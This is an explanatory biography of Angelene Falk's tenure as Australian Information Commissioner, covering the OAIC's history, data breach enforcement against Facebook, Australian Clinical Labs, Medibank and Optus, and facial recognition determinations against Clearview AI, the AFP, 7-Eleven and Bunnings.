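# Angelene Falk: Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner, 2018–2024

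## Falk's career before 2018 and the office she took over

Angelene Falk is an Australian lawyer who led the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the independent federal agency for privacy and freedom of information (FOI), from 24 March 2018 to 15 August 2024. She was acting head for the first five months. Until February 2024 she was both Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner, which are separate statutory posts. The first made her head of the office, responsible for its strategy and budget, and the second involved regulating how government agencies and businesses handle personal information. A third post, FOI Commissioner, covers the public's right to ask for government documents. It was vacant when she took over, so she was responsible for that work too.

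### Training and early career

Falk earned an arts degree and an honours degree in law from Monash University. She also holds a graduate diploma in legal practice and another in intellectual property law, the latter from Melbourne University. The Supreme Court of New South Wales admitted her as a legal practitioner in 1998, according to *Angelene Falk*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

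Falk started out in industrial and discrimination law. In an interview for a media lawyers' journal, which the OAIC (2022) republished, she said she came from a family of educators and had noticed early on that not everyone had equal access to information or the chance to have their case heard. She was drawn to privacy by the harm she saw in practice, such as the disclosure of someone's HIV status to people who had no need to know it. She gave this account four years into a job that covers both access to information and its protection, which may have shaped how she told it. Still, discrimination law is a plausible route into privacy, since much of the harm from a leaked diagnosis comes from how other people then treat the patient.

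Falk joined the OAIC in a senior position in 2012. Two years later she oversaw its work on a set of reforms to the Privacy Act, according to GovTech Review's *Australian Privacy Commissioner named* (2018), and in 2016 she became Deputy Commissioner. Her largest job as deputy was helping agencies and businesses prepare for the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, which would require organisations to disclose when they lost control of people's data. Her slides for one talk on the shceme, *The Notifiable Data Breaches (NDB) scheme*, open by justifying the law on the grounds that 94% of Australians thought a business should tell them if it lost their personal information, and 58% had avoided a business over privacy concerns. OpenGov Asia listed the office's other privacy priorities for 2017–18 as a privacy code for the public service, the effects of the European Union's new data protection regulation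 and a review of the credit reporting code.

### An office designed for three commissioners

The OAIC opened in November 2010 and absorbed an older, free-standing privacy office. Its 2017–18 annual report lists three functions: protecting privacy under the Privacy Act 1988, protecting the public's right to documents under the Freedom of Information Act 1982, and advising on how the government manages its information. Parliament provided for three commissioners. The first were John McMillan as Information Commissioner and head of the office, Timothy Pilgrim as Privacy Commissioner, and James Popple as Freedom of Information Commissioner. In an iTnews *Q&A*, McMillan said the office had 85 staff, with about 60 working on privacy in Sydney and 25 on freedom of information in Canberra.

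Before 2010, a person whose freedom of information request had been refused could pay A$40 for an internal review by the agency, then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reconsiders government decisions. The new law added a free review by the Information Commissioner, known as an IC review. Applicants needed neither a lawyer nor a prior internal review. Applications multiplied and a backlog soon built up. *Bills Digest no. 44 2014–15* (Neilsen, 2014), a briefing for members of parliament, gives the office's own figures. The office completed 0.37 reviews a day in its first 18 months and 4.7 a day by March 2014. In the last year of that period, the wait before work began on a new application fell from 206 days to 40.

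By then the government had decided to close the office. The May 2014 budget proposed to move the Privacy Commissioner into the Australian Human Rights Commission, send freedom of information reviews straight to the AAT, and split the remaining duties between the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Attorney-General's Department. The government expected to save A$10.2 million over four years from an agency that ran on A$10.6 million a year. McMillan said he had heard of the plan only a week earlier, according to iTnews' *Information Commissioner out as privacy/FOI office shut down*.

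The Attorney-General, George Brandis, argued that two layers of review caused the delays and that a single tribunal would be simpler for everyone. Some of the system's heaviest users agreed. Michael McKinnon, freedom of information editor at the public broadcaster ABC, complained that an appeal sat for 220 days before anyone looked at it, and that agencies took advantage of such delays. Peter Timmins, a lawyer who wrote the blog Open and Shut, objected that the AAT's application fee of A$816 would put a challenge beyond most citizens. He blamed the backlog on a lack of resources, as did Richard Mulgan, a professor at the Australian National University. Mulgan added that applicants are not helped if the queue shortens because people can't afford to join it. The 2014 figures lend Timmins and Mulgan some support, because the wait had dropped sharply before any change in the law, but the figures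 came from an agency defending its own existence.

The bill passed the House of Representatives on 28 October 2014 and reached the Senate two days later. Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment (New Arrangements) Bill 2014* (2014) records that it lapsed in April 2016 without a Senate vote. Labor and the Greens opposed abolition, as reportedly did most independents and minor parties, according to The Canberra Times' *Freedom of information law overseen by one man working from home*.

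The office survived in law, but the government had already run much of it down. It had funded the OAIC only to the end of 2014, and many staff left early. McMillan told senators that by December he and Popple were the only members of the Canberra team left, both working remotely, and that the Sydney staff had shrunk from 79 in July to 62, according to iTnews' *OAIC Canberra office down to two staff* (2014). Popple left for the AAT the same month, and the government did not replace him. Open and Shut's *Australia going backwards on protection* (2015) put the whole office at about 65 people in mid-2015, against an initial estimate that it would need 100.

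McMillan resigned that July to become the New South Wales Ombudsman, and Pilgrim's five-year term as Privacy Commissioner was about to expire, which would have left all three posts vacant by the end of the month. The government made Pilgrim acting Information Commissioner with charge of all three functions, as iTnews reported in *OAIC limps on as Pilgrim gets three more months* (2015). The law allowed this because the Information Commissioner can use the powers of the other two commissioners. The three-month stopgap became the normal arrangement, and the post of FOI Commissioner stayed vacant. In late 2016, according to Computerworld's *Angelene Falk confirmed as Australia's new privacy czar*, Pilgrim became Information Commissioner in his own right and kept the privacy title.

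### Falk's appointments

Pilgrim retired on 23 March 2018, and Falk began acting in both his posts the next day. The government took five months to choose a permanent successor, appointing Falk for three years from 16 August 2018. Attorney-General Christian Porter stressed the online environment and cited her part in the data breach scheme. iTnews described the workload she inherited as unprecedented. Besides the breach scheme, the office would soon help oversee the Consumer Data Right, which would let people obtain the data businesses held about them and pass it to accredited third parties.

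The blog post *Australian Information Commissioner appointed* congratulated Falk but objected that the government was keeping to one commissioner where the law provided for three. It also noted that the most recent information policy publication on the OAIC's website was four years old. This is fair evidence that policy work suffered under the arrangement, since policy advice can be put off, while privacy complaints and document disputes keep arriving whether or not anyone is free to handle them.

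In August 2021 Attorney-General Michaelia Cash reappointed Falk for a second three-year term. In the OAIC's announcement (2021), Falk said her aims included regulating the online environment and "high privacy impact technologies", advising on reform of the Privacy Act, and getting agencies to publish more government information without waiting for requests. The same month her deputy, Elizabeth Hampton, began acting as FOI Commissioner, more than six years after Popple left. Leo Hardiman took up the post in April 2022 (Hampton, 2022, *Affidavit of Elizabeth Hampton affirmed on 5 August 2022*).

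### The Privacy Act and the data breach scheme

Most of Falk's best-known decisions rest on the Privacy Act and its 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). The principles are broad and do not mention particular technologies. APP 3, for instance, restricts what personal information an organisation may collect. APP 11 requires the organisation to take "reasonable steps" to keep that information secure, as *Part 1* of the OAIC's guide to data breaches explains. What counts as reasonable depends on the organisation and the risks its data carries, so it is often open to dispute.

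The Act covers federal government agencies and organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. It also covers some organisations regardless of size, including private health services and businesses that trade in personal information. It does not cover most small businesses, registered political parties, state authorities, journalism by media organisations or employers' records about their staff. Foreign companies are covered if they have an "Australian link", which can mean simply carrying on business in Australia. OAIC's *Part 4* sets out these limits, which also apply to the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme.

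The scheme covers breaches from 22 February 2018 onwards, so it was a month old when Falk took charge. An organisation has to tell the OAIC and the people affected when three conditions hold:

- someone has had unauthorised access to personal information, or the organisation has disclosed it without authority or lost it in a way likely to expose it;
- serious harm to at least one person is likely, for example identity theft, financial loss or violence from a former partner;
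- the organisation has not managed to remove that risk by acting quickly.

An organisation that only suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it, and must give notice as soon as practicable once it has confirmed one. The notice must describe the breach and the kinds of information involved, and recommend how people can protect themselves. If the organisation cannot reach everyone, it must publish the notice on its website and publicise it.

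A voluntary scheme for reporting data breaches had existed since 2008 and drew 114 notifications in 2016–17. In 2018–19, the first full financial year of the compulsory scheme, the office received 939. OAIC's *Part 12* (2020), a submission to a government review of the Privacy Act, described the rise as a sign of greater awareness and compliance. It also reported that some organisations finished their assessment within 30 days but then took months to work out who was at risk, arguing that this was still "as soon as practicable". The office asked for fixed limits of 30 days to notify the commissioner and a further five days to notify individuals.

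An organisation that suffers a data breach may still have complied with the Act if it took reasonable steps to protect its data and gave notice properly. To win a case over a hack, the commissioner therefore has to prove that the organisation's security was inadequate.

### The commissioner's powers

The commissioner's powers range from persuasion to court action, and the OAIC's *Privacy regulatory action policy* states a preference for starting with the gentler ones. Most matters begin with a complaint, which is free to make. If a settlement seems reasonably possible, the office must try conciliation, which means helping the two sides reach an agreement.

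The commissioner can also open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, which is useful when the people affected by a practice may never notice it. In any investigation, she can demand documents and require people to answer questions under oath. She may then accept an enforceable undertaking, a promise by the organisation that a court can enforce.

The next step up is a determination, a formal finding on whether the organisation interfered with someone's privacy. According to OAIC's *Chapter 4* (2020), part of the office's guide to its powers, a determination in Falk's time could order an organisation to stop a practice, take set steps to prevent the breach from recurring, and pay compensation, including for hurt feelings or humiliation. It could not impose a fine.

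Either side had 28 days to take a determination to the AAT, which reviewed the merits afresh and could affirm, vary or set aside the decision. A party could also go to a federal court on the narrower ground that the commissioner had made a legal error or misused her powers. If a private company ignored a determination, the commissioner or the complainant had to ask a court to enforce it. The court would examine for itself whether a breach had occurred, so a company with enough money and patience could have the same question argued more than once.

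Civil penalty proceedings are the strongest measure. The commissioner applies to a federal court within six years of the alleged breach, and only the court can impose the penalty. In Falk's time the Act's general penalty provision applied to a "serious or repeated" interference with privacy, and the Act defined neither word. Separate penalty provisions covered credit reporting. Under OAIC (2023) guidance, an interference is serious if a reasonable person would think so, taking into account how many people it affected, how sensitive the information was and whether the conduct was deliberate or reckless. The penalty money goes to the Commonwealth rather than to victims.

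The maximum penalty for a privacy breach rose partway through Falk's tenure. For breaches before 13 December 2022 it was A$2.22 million per contravention, according to DMAW Lawyers' *OAIC's privacy compliance sweep*. For a company it is now the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained from the breach or, if a court cannot work out that benefit, 30% of its adjusted turnover over the period concerned. Amendments that began in December 2024, after Falk had left, let the commissioner issue infringement notices for some lesser contraventions without going to court. For the breaches that made headlines, Falk could only make a determination that carried no fine, or sue. No court ordered a civil penalty under the Privacy Act until 8 October 2025, according to Wong, in *Australian Clinical Labs*.

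## Court cases over Facebook and large data breaches

### Enforcement priorities

For 2023–24, Falk's last full financial year, the office named four areas for its regulatory work. The OAIC (2024) annual report lists them:

- online platforms, social media and "high privacy impact" technologies, such as facial recognition;
- the security of personal information;
- the privacy safeguards in the Consumer Data Right;
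- the timely and proactive release of government-held information.

The priorities for 2017–18, just before Falk took over, mostly concerned new or revised rules, such as the public service privacy code. In an August 2021 statement on the OAIC website, Falk mentioned three of the four later areas but not data security. By 2023–24 the office was dealing with breaches at the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, which each affected more than nine million people. In July 2025 Falk's successors adopted a new list with broader aims, such as "rebalancing power and information asymmetries". Neither data security nor the Consumer Data Right has its own heading in that list, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing notes for Senate hearings.

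Besides its court cases, the office received 1,012 data breach notifications in 2023–24, 13% more than the year before. Privacy complaints rose 34% to 3,401 in 2022–23, then fell slightly to 3,215 in 2023–24. Staff closed a fifth more complaints that year than the year before and cleared most of the oldest ones, but the number more than a year old rose from 322 to 729 as newer complaints aged. In October 2022 the office set up a Major Investigations branch for two years to handle the most serious breaches.

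### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Falk had been acting commissioner for less than two weeks when the office opened an investigation into Facebook in April 2018. It concerned This is Your Digital Life, an app that the researcher Aleksandr Kogan offered to Facebook users. Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect details about anyone who installed it and data that friends had shared with that person. The New Daily (2024) reported that Kogan passed information from the app to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. Information Age reported that about 80 million users were affected worldwide.

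On 9 March 2020 Falk sued Facebook Inc, the American parent company now called Meta, and its subsidiary Facebook Ireland. It was the office's first attempt to win a civil penalty. She alleged that between March 2014 and May 2015 the companies had disclosed Australians' personal information to the app in breach of APP 6, which generally allows an organisation to use or disclose personal information only for the purpose for which it was collected. She also alleged that they had breached APP 11 by failing to take reasonable steps to protect the data. She argued that these breaches were serious and repeated.

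More than 311,000 Australian users were affected, judging by the number of people who could later claim compensation in SBS's *How to check if you're eligible to claim part of this $50m*. Only 53 people in Australia had installed the app, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Australians Invited to Claim Share of A$50 Million Meta Payout*. If the rest were all friends of those 53, each would have had nearly 5,900 friends, so many were presumably friends of people who had installed it overseas. Almost all of those affected had never used the app, so they had no chance to read or refuse its terms.

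Meta maintained that the leaked data came largely from American users and that there was no evidence it included Australians' data. The commissioner alleged that giving the information to the app was itself unlawful and exposed people to the risk of political profiling, so her case did not depend on proving that Australians' data had been leaked.

For three years the commissioner and Facebook argued over whether the American company, Facebook Inc, had to answer the claim. Facebook Inc said that Facebook Ireland provided the service to Australians and that it did not itself carry on business in Australia. Until December 2022 the Privacy Act also required a foreign company to have collected or held the information in Australia, and Facebook Inc disputed that it had. A Federal Court judge ruled against it in September 2020, and three appeal judges agreed in February 2022. The appeal court relied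 on the cookies (small tracking files) that Facebook Inc placed on Australian users' devices and on the login software it managed for Australian app developers. On that reasoning, a company can do business in Australia without having its own office, staff or customers there. The rulings were preliminary, so the commissioner had to show only an arguable case, and Meta could have raised the point again at trial.

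Startup Daily reported that Meta took the dispute to the High Court. The court initially agreed to hear the appeal but withdrew its permission in March 2023, after a change in the rules for serving court papers overseas had made the question much less important.

The Federal Court sent the parties to mediation, which began in February 2024. They settled on 17 December 2024, four months after Falk left office. Without admitting liability, Meta gave an enforceable undertaking to fund a A$50 million payment program, and the OAIC withdrew its case, according to the OAIC's *Landmark settlement of $50m from Meta for Australian users* and its later Senate briefing. InnovationAus' *Meta to pay $50m over Cambridge Analytica data harvesting* reports that Elizabeth Tydd, Falk's successor as Information Commissioner, called it the largest payment ever dedicated to concerns about Australians' privacy.

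To claim, a person must have held a Facebook account between 2 November 2013 and 17 December 2015, spent at least 30 days of that period in Australia, and either installed the app or been friends with someone who had. One class of payment is for people who can show a specific loss, and another is for those who felt only "generalised concern or embarrassment". If all 311,000 claimed and received equal shares, each would get about A$160. Any money left over goes to the Commonwealth.

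Registrations closed on 31 December 2025, according to the OAIC's *Australians eligible for Cambridge Analytica payment program must register by 31 December*. The administrator, the consultancy KPMG, was due to start calculating entitlements in the first half of 2026, and Particle.news expected payments from August. Meta has until 17 December 2026 to tell the OAIC the total amount to be distributed.

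The law firm MinterEllison's *Meta's $50m reckoning* presented the settlement as a sign of a tougher regulator. The trade publication Insurance Business' *US state court slams Meta with a fine bigger than the GDP* (2026) was less favourable, pointing out that a US state with less than a tenth of Australia's population had just won a far larger sum from the same company. The comparison is rough, because Meta settled in Australia without any finding against it. A drawback of settling was that no court decided whether Facebook's sharing of friends' data had broken the Privacy Act.

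### Australian Clinical Labs

On 2 November 2023 Falk sued Australian Clinical Labs (ACL), one of the country's largest private hospital pathology businesses. The case led to the first penalty under the Privacy Act, A$5.8 million, in October 2025. ACL admitted the contraventions before trial. *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment by Halley (2025), sets out what the two sides had agreed.

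In December 2021 ACL bought the assets of Medlab, a smaller company whose work included fertility assessments and tests for sexually transmitted diseases. ACL planned to move Medlab's systems into its own by mid-2022, but before the purchase it had missed some of the weaknesses in those systems. Medlab's server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting nearly two years earlier. Medlab did not encrypt its files, staff could log in remotely without a second proof of identity, and the firewalls kept only an hour of records. In February 2022 a criminal group called Quantum broke in, demanded a ransom and took 86 gigabytes of data. The systems held information on more than 223,000 people.

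ACL relied on an outside security firm, StickmanCyber, to investigate. The firm monitored only 3 of at least 127 infected computers and thought the threat to publish the data was "merely a scare tactic". By 21 March ACL had decided it had no breach to report. Four days later the government's Australian Cyber Security Centre warned ACL that Medlab might have been the victim of a ransomware attack, and ACL replied that it did not believe any data had left its systems. On 16 June the centre told ACL that the data was on the dark web. ACL notified the commissioner on 10 July, although it later admitted it could have done so within two or three days.

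This was the first court ruling to interpret the security duty in APP 11. Halley held that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, including any previous attacks on the organisation. An organisation does not have to find the best possible protection, but it cannot meet the duty just by handing the job to a contractor. Medibank and Optus will have to argue their cases under this interpretation.

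The penalty covered three failures. The table compares the penalty for each with the maximum at the time and with what the maximum would be at A$50 million per contravention. Since December 2022, the maximum for a company has been at least A$50 million per contravention.

| Failure | Contraventions | Penalty | Maximum at the time | Maximum at A$50 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security | 223,000 | A$4.2 million | A$495 billion | A$11.15 trillion |
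| Inadequate assessment of the breach | 1 | A$800,000 | A$2.2 million | A$50 million |
| Late notice to the commissioner | 1 | A$800,000 | A$2.2 million | A$50 million |

The security figure is so large because the Act penalises a serious interference with the privacy of "an individual", and Halley therefore counted one contravention for each person. But these contraventions all arose from a single course of conduct, and a penalty must not be oppressive, so ACL paid about A$19 per person for the security failure. It paid more than a third of the maximum for each of the other two failures.

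Halley wrote that the seriousness of the case, taken alone, would suggest that A$5.8 million was "manifestly inadequate". ACL had made a net profit of A$178.2 million in the year of the attack. But it had not gained from the contraventions or acted deliberately, had no record of similar conduct, and had cooperated, apologised and improved its security. The commissioner and ACL had also proposed the figure together, and courts usually accept an agreed penalty that falls within the permissible range, so the case is a weak guide to what a court would impose after a contested trial. ACL also paid A$400,000 towards the commissioner's costs.

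The agreed case was narrower than the one Falk had brought. Her claim covered failings from May 2021, before ACL owned Medlab, until September 2022, and her office referred to "millions of Australians" in its annual report when discussing both ACL and Medibank. ACL admitted only failings involving the Medlab systems, from the purchase until mid-July 2022. Halley called the case the first civil penalty proceeding under the Act, which is not quite right, because Falk had sued Facebook more than three years earlier.

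The higher maximum had been under discussion before the Optus and Medibank breaches. In a March 2022 interview, which the OAIC republished, Falk pointed to a draft bill that would bring privacy penalties into line with consumer law. Parliament passed the increase late that year, after the breaches. The law firm Allens, in *2025 regulatory enforcement trends and what they mean for the year ahead*, calculated that ACL's theoretical maximum would have exceeded A$11 trillion under the new rules. No court would impose a penalty close to that figure or to the old theoretical maximum. The increase probably matters more for failures that count as a single contravention. A company that seriously delayed telling the commissioner about a breach previously faced a maximum penalty of A$2.2 million, which a business of ACL's size could easily absorb.

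### Medibank

The Medibank case, which the office filed on 5 June 2024, is much larger. Hackers stole data on 9.7 million current and former customers in 2022. When Medibank refused to pay a ransom, the hackers released health claims data on the dark web in stages, according to AustLII's *Litigation and Investigations*. Hospital + Healthcare's *Information Commissioner sues Medibank* reports that Falk opened the investigation that led to the case. Tydd was acting in her place when the office filed it.

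The office alleges that Medibank failed to take reasonable steps to protect its customers' information from March 2021 to October 2022. It alleges in court documents that the attackers used a contractor's login details, which malware had stolen from the contractor's home computer. Medibank's remote access system did not require a second proof of identity, and staff did not properly follow up alerts from its security software. Medibank said it would defend the case, according to iTnews' *Medibank taken to court by Australia’s privacy watchdog*. The figure in The New Daily's *Medibank could face $21.5 trillion fine over data theft* (2024) is a very poor guide to the likely penalty because, like the A$495 billion for ACL, it was calculated by multiplying the old maximum by the number of customers.

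Medibank had tried to pause the investigation until a customer class action ended, but the Federal Court refused in February 2024, as Wotton Kearney's *Data Breach Class Actions* records. In the class action, Medibank also tried to keep outside experts' reports on the attack confidential, arguing that it had commissioned them to obtain legal advice. It lost, and in 2026 was refused permission to appeal, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Lawyers for litigation*. Justice Jonathan Beach has set the penalty case for trial in October 2027, MLex's *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027* (2026) reported.

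### Optus

Optus disclosed its breach on 22 September 2022, and Falk opened an investigation the next month. The investigation was still running when she left in August 2024. Her successors made the allegations and decided to sue, filing the case on 8 August 2025.

The Australian Information Commissioner alleges that Optus failed to protect the information of about 9.5 million people from October 2019 to September 2022, according to the OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*. The commissioner argues that the company did not manage its security risks in a way that matched its size and the amount of data it held. Optus said it would respond to the claims in due course, iTnews' *Optus to answer privacy court case stemming from 2022 data breach* reported. The office again counts one contravention per person. The New Daily (2025) observed that the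 full penalty would be impossible to impose, since Optus's parent company, Singtel, was worth only about A$101.5 billion.

Optus also faces a customer class action and a suit by the telecommunications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, over the same breach. Beach will hear all three cases together in an eight-week trial from 7 June 2027 (Sinha, 2025, *Optus class action, regulatory cases over Australian data breach to be heard*). In June 2026 Beach let the class action applicants intervene in the privacy case. Customers might benefit from compensation in that case, and Beach thought it would be "slightly strange" to shut them out (Maguire, 2026, *Optus data-breach class allowed to intervene in Australian watchdog's case*).

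Falk's office was also still investigating the consumer lender Latitude and the law firm HWL Ebsworth when she left. Allens described both investigations as still open in early 2026. Hackers attacked both companies in 2023, so unlike Optus and Medibank, they could face the higher maximum penalty if the office sues.

### Criticism of the pace

The Optus case reached court almost three years after the breach and more than a year after the telecommunications regulator had sued the company. The consumer body ACCAN (2025) welcomed the case as a clear message to the telecommunications industry. Sinha (2025) reported in *Optus class action criticizes Australian watchdog's 'leisurely' privacy lawsuit* that a week later, lawyers for the class action complained about how slowly the office wanted to proceed, and Beach pushed back against its "leisurely" timetable.

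Some of the delay in these cases was outside the office's control. Meta spent three years contesting jurisdiction, Medibank tried to halt the investigation, and Beach could not fit the Optus trial into 2026. But the office has also been slow where it could decide a matter alone. In August 2021, under Falk, it announced an investigation into how Optus handled the details of customers who wanted unlisted phone numbers. It did not find a breach of APP 11 until June 2026, nearly seven years after the conduct had ended, according to Telecompaper's *Privacy watchdog finds Optus breached privacy obligations over White Pages*. The breach affected 51,000 customers, according to iTnews' *Marathon OAIC investigation finds Optus breached 51,000 customers' privacy*.

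The Optus and Medibank breaches came to light within weeks of each other, but the office sued Medibank 14 months before it sued Optus. Limited resources probably explain part of the gap. The office seems to have been able to prepare only one case of this size at a time, although the evidence against Optus may have been harder to assemble.

In her statement in the 2023–24 annual report, Falk described the OAIC as "a confident regulator able to use the full range of our regulatory powers" and cited the civil penalty cases. She also wrote that there was a "compelling case" for more resources because the office's budget was due to shrink while its work grew, with at least 37 pieces of legislation now giving it duties or requiring others to consult it. The growing backlog of old complaints supports her case for resources. Her claim about confidence is harder to judge. The office had never sought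 a civil penalty before she took over, and under her it filed three cases, against Facebook, ACL and Medibank. All three were unresolved when she signed the statement on her last day in the job.

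## Facial recognition rulings and Falk's views on AI

Falk's rulings on facial recognition were determinations, so none carried a fine. In late 2021 she published three, against the American company Clearview AI, the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and the convenience store chain 7-Eleven. The hardest legal question, in the Clearview case, was whether the Privacy Act applies to a foreign company that copies photographs from the public internet.

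### How Clearview's tool worked

Clearview sold its tool mainly to police. It worked in four steps:

1. A web crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, copied photographs of people from social media and other public sites. By 2021 Clearview had more than three billion images.
2. Software turned each face into a biometric template, a set of numbers describing it. Kneller, Lynch and Pace (2023), in *The decision is clear*, call these templates "vectors".
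3. A user uploaded a photograph of the person they wanted to identify, and the software computed a template for that face too.
4. The software looked for similar templates in its database and showed the user the matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from.

The links made the tool powerful, since a page that shows someone's photograph often gives their name as well.

### The Clearview determination

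Falk's office began asking questions about Clearview in January 2020 and opened a formal investigation that March, according to Sadler's *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians*. In July it partnered with the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office. The two regulators gathered evidence together but reached separate decisions under their own laws, according to a joint statement from the OAIC (2021). Canadian regulators published the results of their own inquiry, *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), before Falk ruled.

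Falk made her determination on 14 October 2021 and published it on 3 November. The OAIC (2021) listed five breaches. Clearview had:

- collected sensitive information without consent;
- collected personal information by unfair means;
- failed to take reasonable steps to tell people it was doing so;
- failed to take reasonable steps to check that the information it disclosed was accurate;
- failed to take reasonable steps to set up practices and systems for complying with the privacy principles.

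Clearview first argued that it did not handle personal information. Falk found that the images were personal information, which seems hard to dispute because Clearview's product existed to identify the people in them.

Clearview's second defence was that, as an American company, it was outside Falk's jurisdiction. Its lawyer, Mark Love, told Reuters that it did no business in Australia and had no users there (Kaye (2021), in *Australia says U.S. facial recognition software firm Clearview breached privacy law*). The company said it had stopped marketing in Australia once the inquiry began and now refused Australian requests for accounts. But the AFP and police in Victoria, Queensland and South Australia had used free trials. Falk also relied on the collection itself, which she described as automated, repeated, large-scale and fundamental to Clearview's business. Clearview had continued to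 collect images of Australians' faces and show them to customers elsewhere after losing its Australian users.

Clearview also claimed that the Act did not cover it because its turnover was below A$3 million, but Sadler reports that the company gave Falk no evidence of this.

Falk held that posting a photograph on social media does not "unambiguously indicate agreement" to an unknown company collecting it for profit. Most platforms forbid scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, so users had reason to expect that their photographs would not be collected this way. She accepted that a search tool might have some public benefit but found the intrusion disproportionate, because only a fraction of the people in the database would ever be connected with a police investigation. She listed risks including misidentification and identity theft, and noted that people cannot cancel or reissue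 their biometric information after a leak.

Falk ordered Clearview to stop collecting facial images and templates from people in Australia and to destroy those it already had within 90 days. She could have asked a court for a civil penalty but did not.

### The tribunal's narrower view

Clearview applied to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) on the day Falk published her decision. On 8 May 2023 the AAT agreed with her that the Privacy Act applied. It asked whether Clearview repeatedly did things in Australia that made up or supported its business, and reasoned that Clearview did so each time its crawler took an image from a server in Australia. It made no difference that Clearview had no Australian office or revenue and that no human was involved (Smith, Bloch and colleagues, *Ever-expanding jurisdiction*, 2023).

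The AAT rejected two of the OAIC's broader arguments. It found that Clearview was not carrying on business in Australia when it copied Australians' photographs from a social network's overseas servers, or from a website with an Australian address but a foreign server. On this reasoning, a scraper that avoided Australian servers might escape the Act while still collecting large numbers of Australians' faces. Smith and colleagues suggested that foreign companies consider blocking their own access to Australian servers. Since amendments in December 2022, however, the Act has applied to all the personal information that a company with a link to Australia handles anywhere in the world. Lawyers generally regard this as an unintended result of the drafting.

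The AAT found that Clearview had breached APP 3.3, which requires consent for collecting sensitive information, and APP 1.2, which requires systems for compliance. It did not consider the scraping unfair, according to Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act*. It also rejected the small business defence, finding that Clearview had turnover above A$3 million and disclosed personal information for a benefit.

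The AAT planned a further hearing to settle what Clearview had to do, but Clearview withdrew on 8 August 2023, before that hearing. Falk's original determination therefore stayed in force, including the findings the AAT had not adopted. Clearview had given up its chance of a narrower order, but the original order would have an effect only if Clearview complied or someone enforced it.

### The decision not to enforce the order

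In early 2024, media reports alleged that Clearview was still collecting Australians' images. According to How's *OAIC won't pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach*, Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, had said it was impossible to tell whether an Australian citizen or resident appeared in any of its images. If so, Clearview could hardly have found and deleted every Australian's image, but the OAIC would have struggled to prove that it had not, for the same reason.

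On 21 August 2024, six days after Falk left office, Carly Kind announced that further action against Clearview was not warranted "at this time". Kind had taken over as Privacy Commissioner that February. She said the media reports contained no new information and relied on what Clearview had told the AAT in 2023 (OAIC, 2024). She added that regulators in at least three jurisdictions had already investigated the company and that it had faced a class action in the United States. She stressed that the determination still stood.

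Papers the OAIC released under a freedom of information request show that by the end of June, while Falk was still in charge, the office had decided against going to court. Its lawyers estimated that enforcement would cost A$550,000 if Clearview contested the case and A$210,000 if it did not. A contested case could take one to two years or longer to reach judgment. Falk asked about the costs and timetable on 25 June, the day the commissioners were due to discuss the matter, and Kind wanted to speak to her before deciding to take no further action. Staff also noted that, according to the mediator in the American class action, Clearview could not have paid a court judgment.

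The lawyers' draft of the public statement gave a plainer reason than the final version. They wrote that there was no evidence that Clearview was breaching the order, and that the limits of current technology made a breach hard to establish. They advised against discussing what the office had learned, because that would "only highlight our limitations in preventing scraping".

The legal scholar Rita Matulionyte called the outcome disappointing. In *Australia's privacy regulator drops face recognition case against predatory Clearview AI* (2024), she objected that there was no evidence Clearview had ever complied, and that the office had chosen not to use its power to seek enforcement in court. She blamed weak privacy laws and a lack of resources.

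The experience of other countries only partly supports her case for stronger powers. Matulionyte herself notes that France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview heavily and imposed further penalties when it did not comply. The British regulator fined it £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year for lack of jurisdiction (Panopticon, *Clearview AI succeeds in jurisdictional appeal before the First-tier Tribunal*, 2023). A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025 (Dittel, *Listen world Clearview will not degrade the GDPR*, 2025). The power to fine does not seem to have been enough to control a company with few ties to the countries concerned. Still, a court order would have tested Clearview's compliance, and without one Australians cannot know whether it deleted anything.

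### The Australian Federal Police and 7-Eleven

Falk had more influence over Clearview's Australian users. Members of an AFP-led centre to combat child exploitation tried the tool between 2 November 2019 and 22 January 2020. They uploaded photographs of Australians to test it and, in some cases, to identify suspects and victims in active investigations. In December 2021 Falk found that the AFP had not first completed a privacy impact assessment, which a binding code requires of government agencies for high-risk projects. The AFP had also not looked into Clearview's security or accuracy before sending pictures of victims to the overseas company. The OAIC (2021) reported that the AFP's systems could not keep an accurate record of the trial.

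Falk acknowledged that facial recognition could benefit the public with suitable safeguards, and she did not rule out police use of it. She ordered the AFP to bring in an independent assessor, make any necessary changes the assessor recommended and retrain relevant staff. The legal blog post *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021) called the determination belated and its effect uncertain. But the assessor had to report to her office, which could then check whether the AFP had fixed its systems.

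Police could point to the rescue of abused children, but 7-Eleven had a much weaker reason for collecting faces. It wanted to know what customers thought of their visit, and it captured images of their faces through the tablets on which they gave feedback. After a seven-month investigation, Falk found that the chain had breached customers' privacy by secretly collecting the images in 700 stores, Sadler reported.

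### Bunnings and Kmart

The next cases fell between these two because the retailers were trying to prevent crime. In 2022 the consumer group CHOICE reported that the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount store Kmart were scanning customers' faces. This prompted the OAIC to investigate, according to CHOICE's *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*. Falk left before either investigation was finished, and Kind made both decisions.

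Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. The system compared everyone who walked in with a database of people Bunnings considered high-risk, such as those who had threatened staff. An employee checked the images in any match before anyone acted, and the system deleted unmatched images within 4.17 milliseconds on average, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*. Kind ruled against Bunnings in October 2024.

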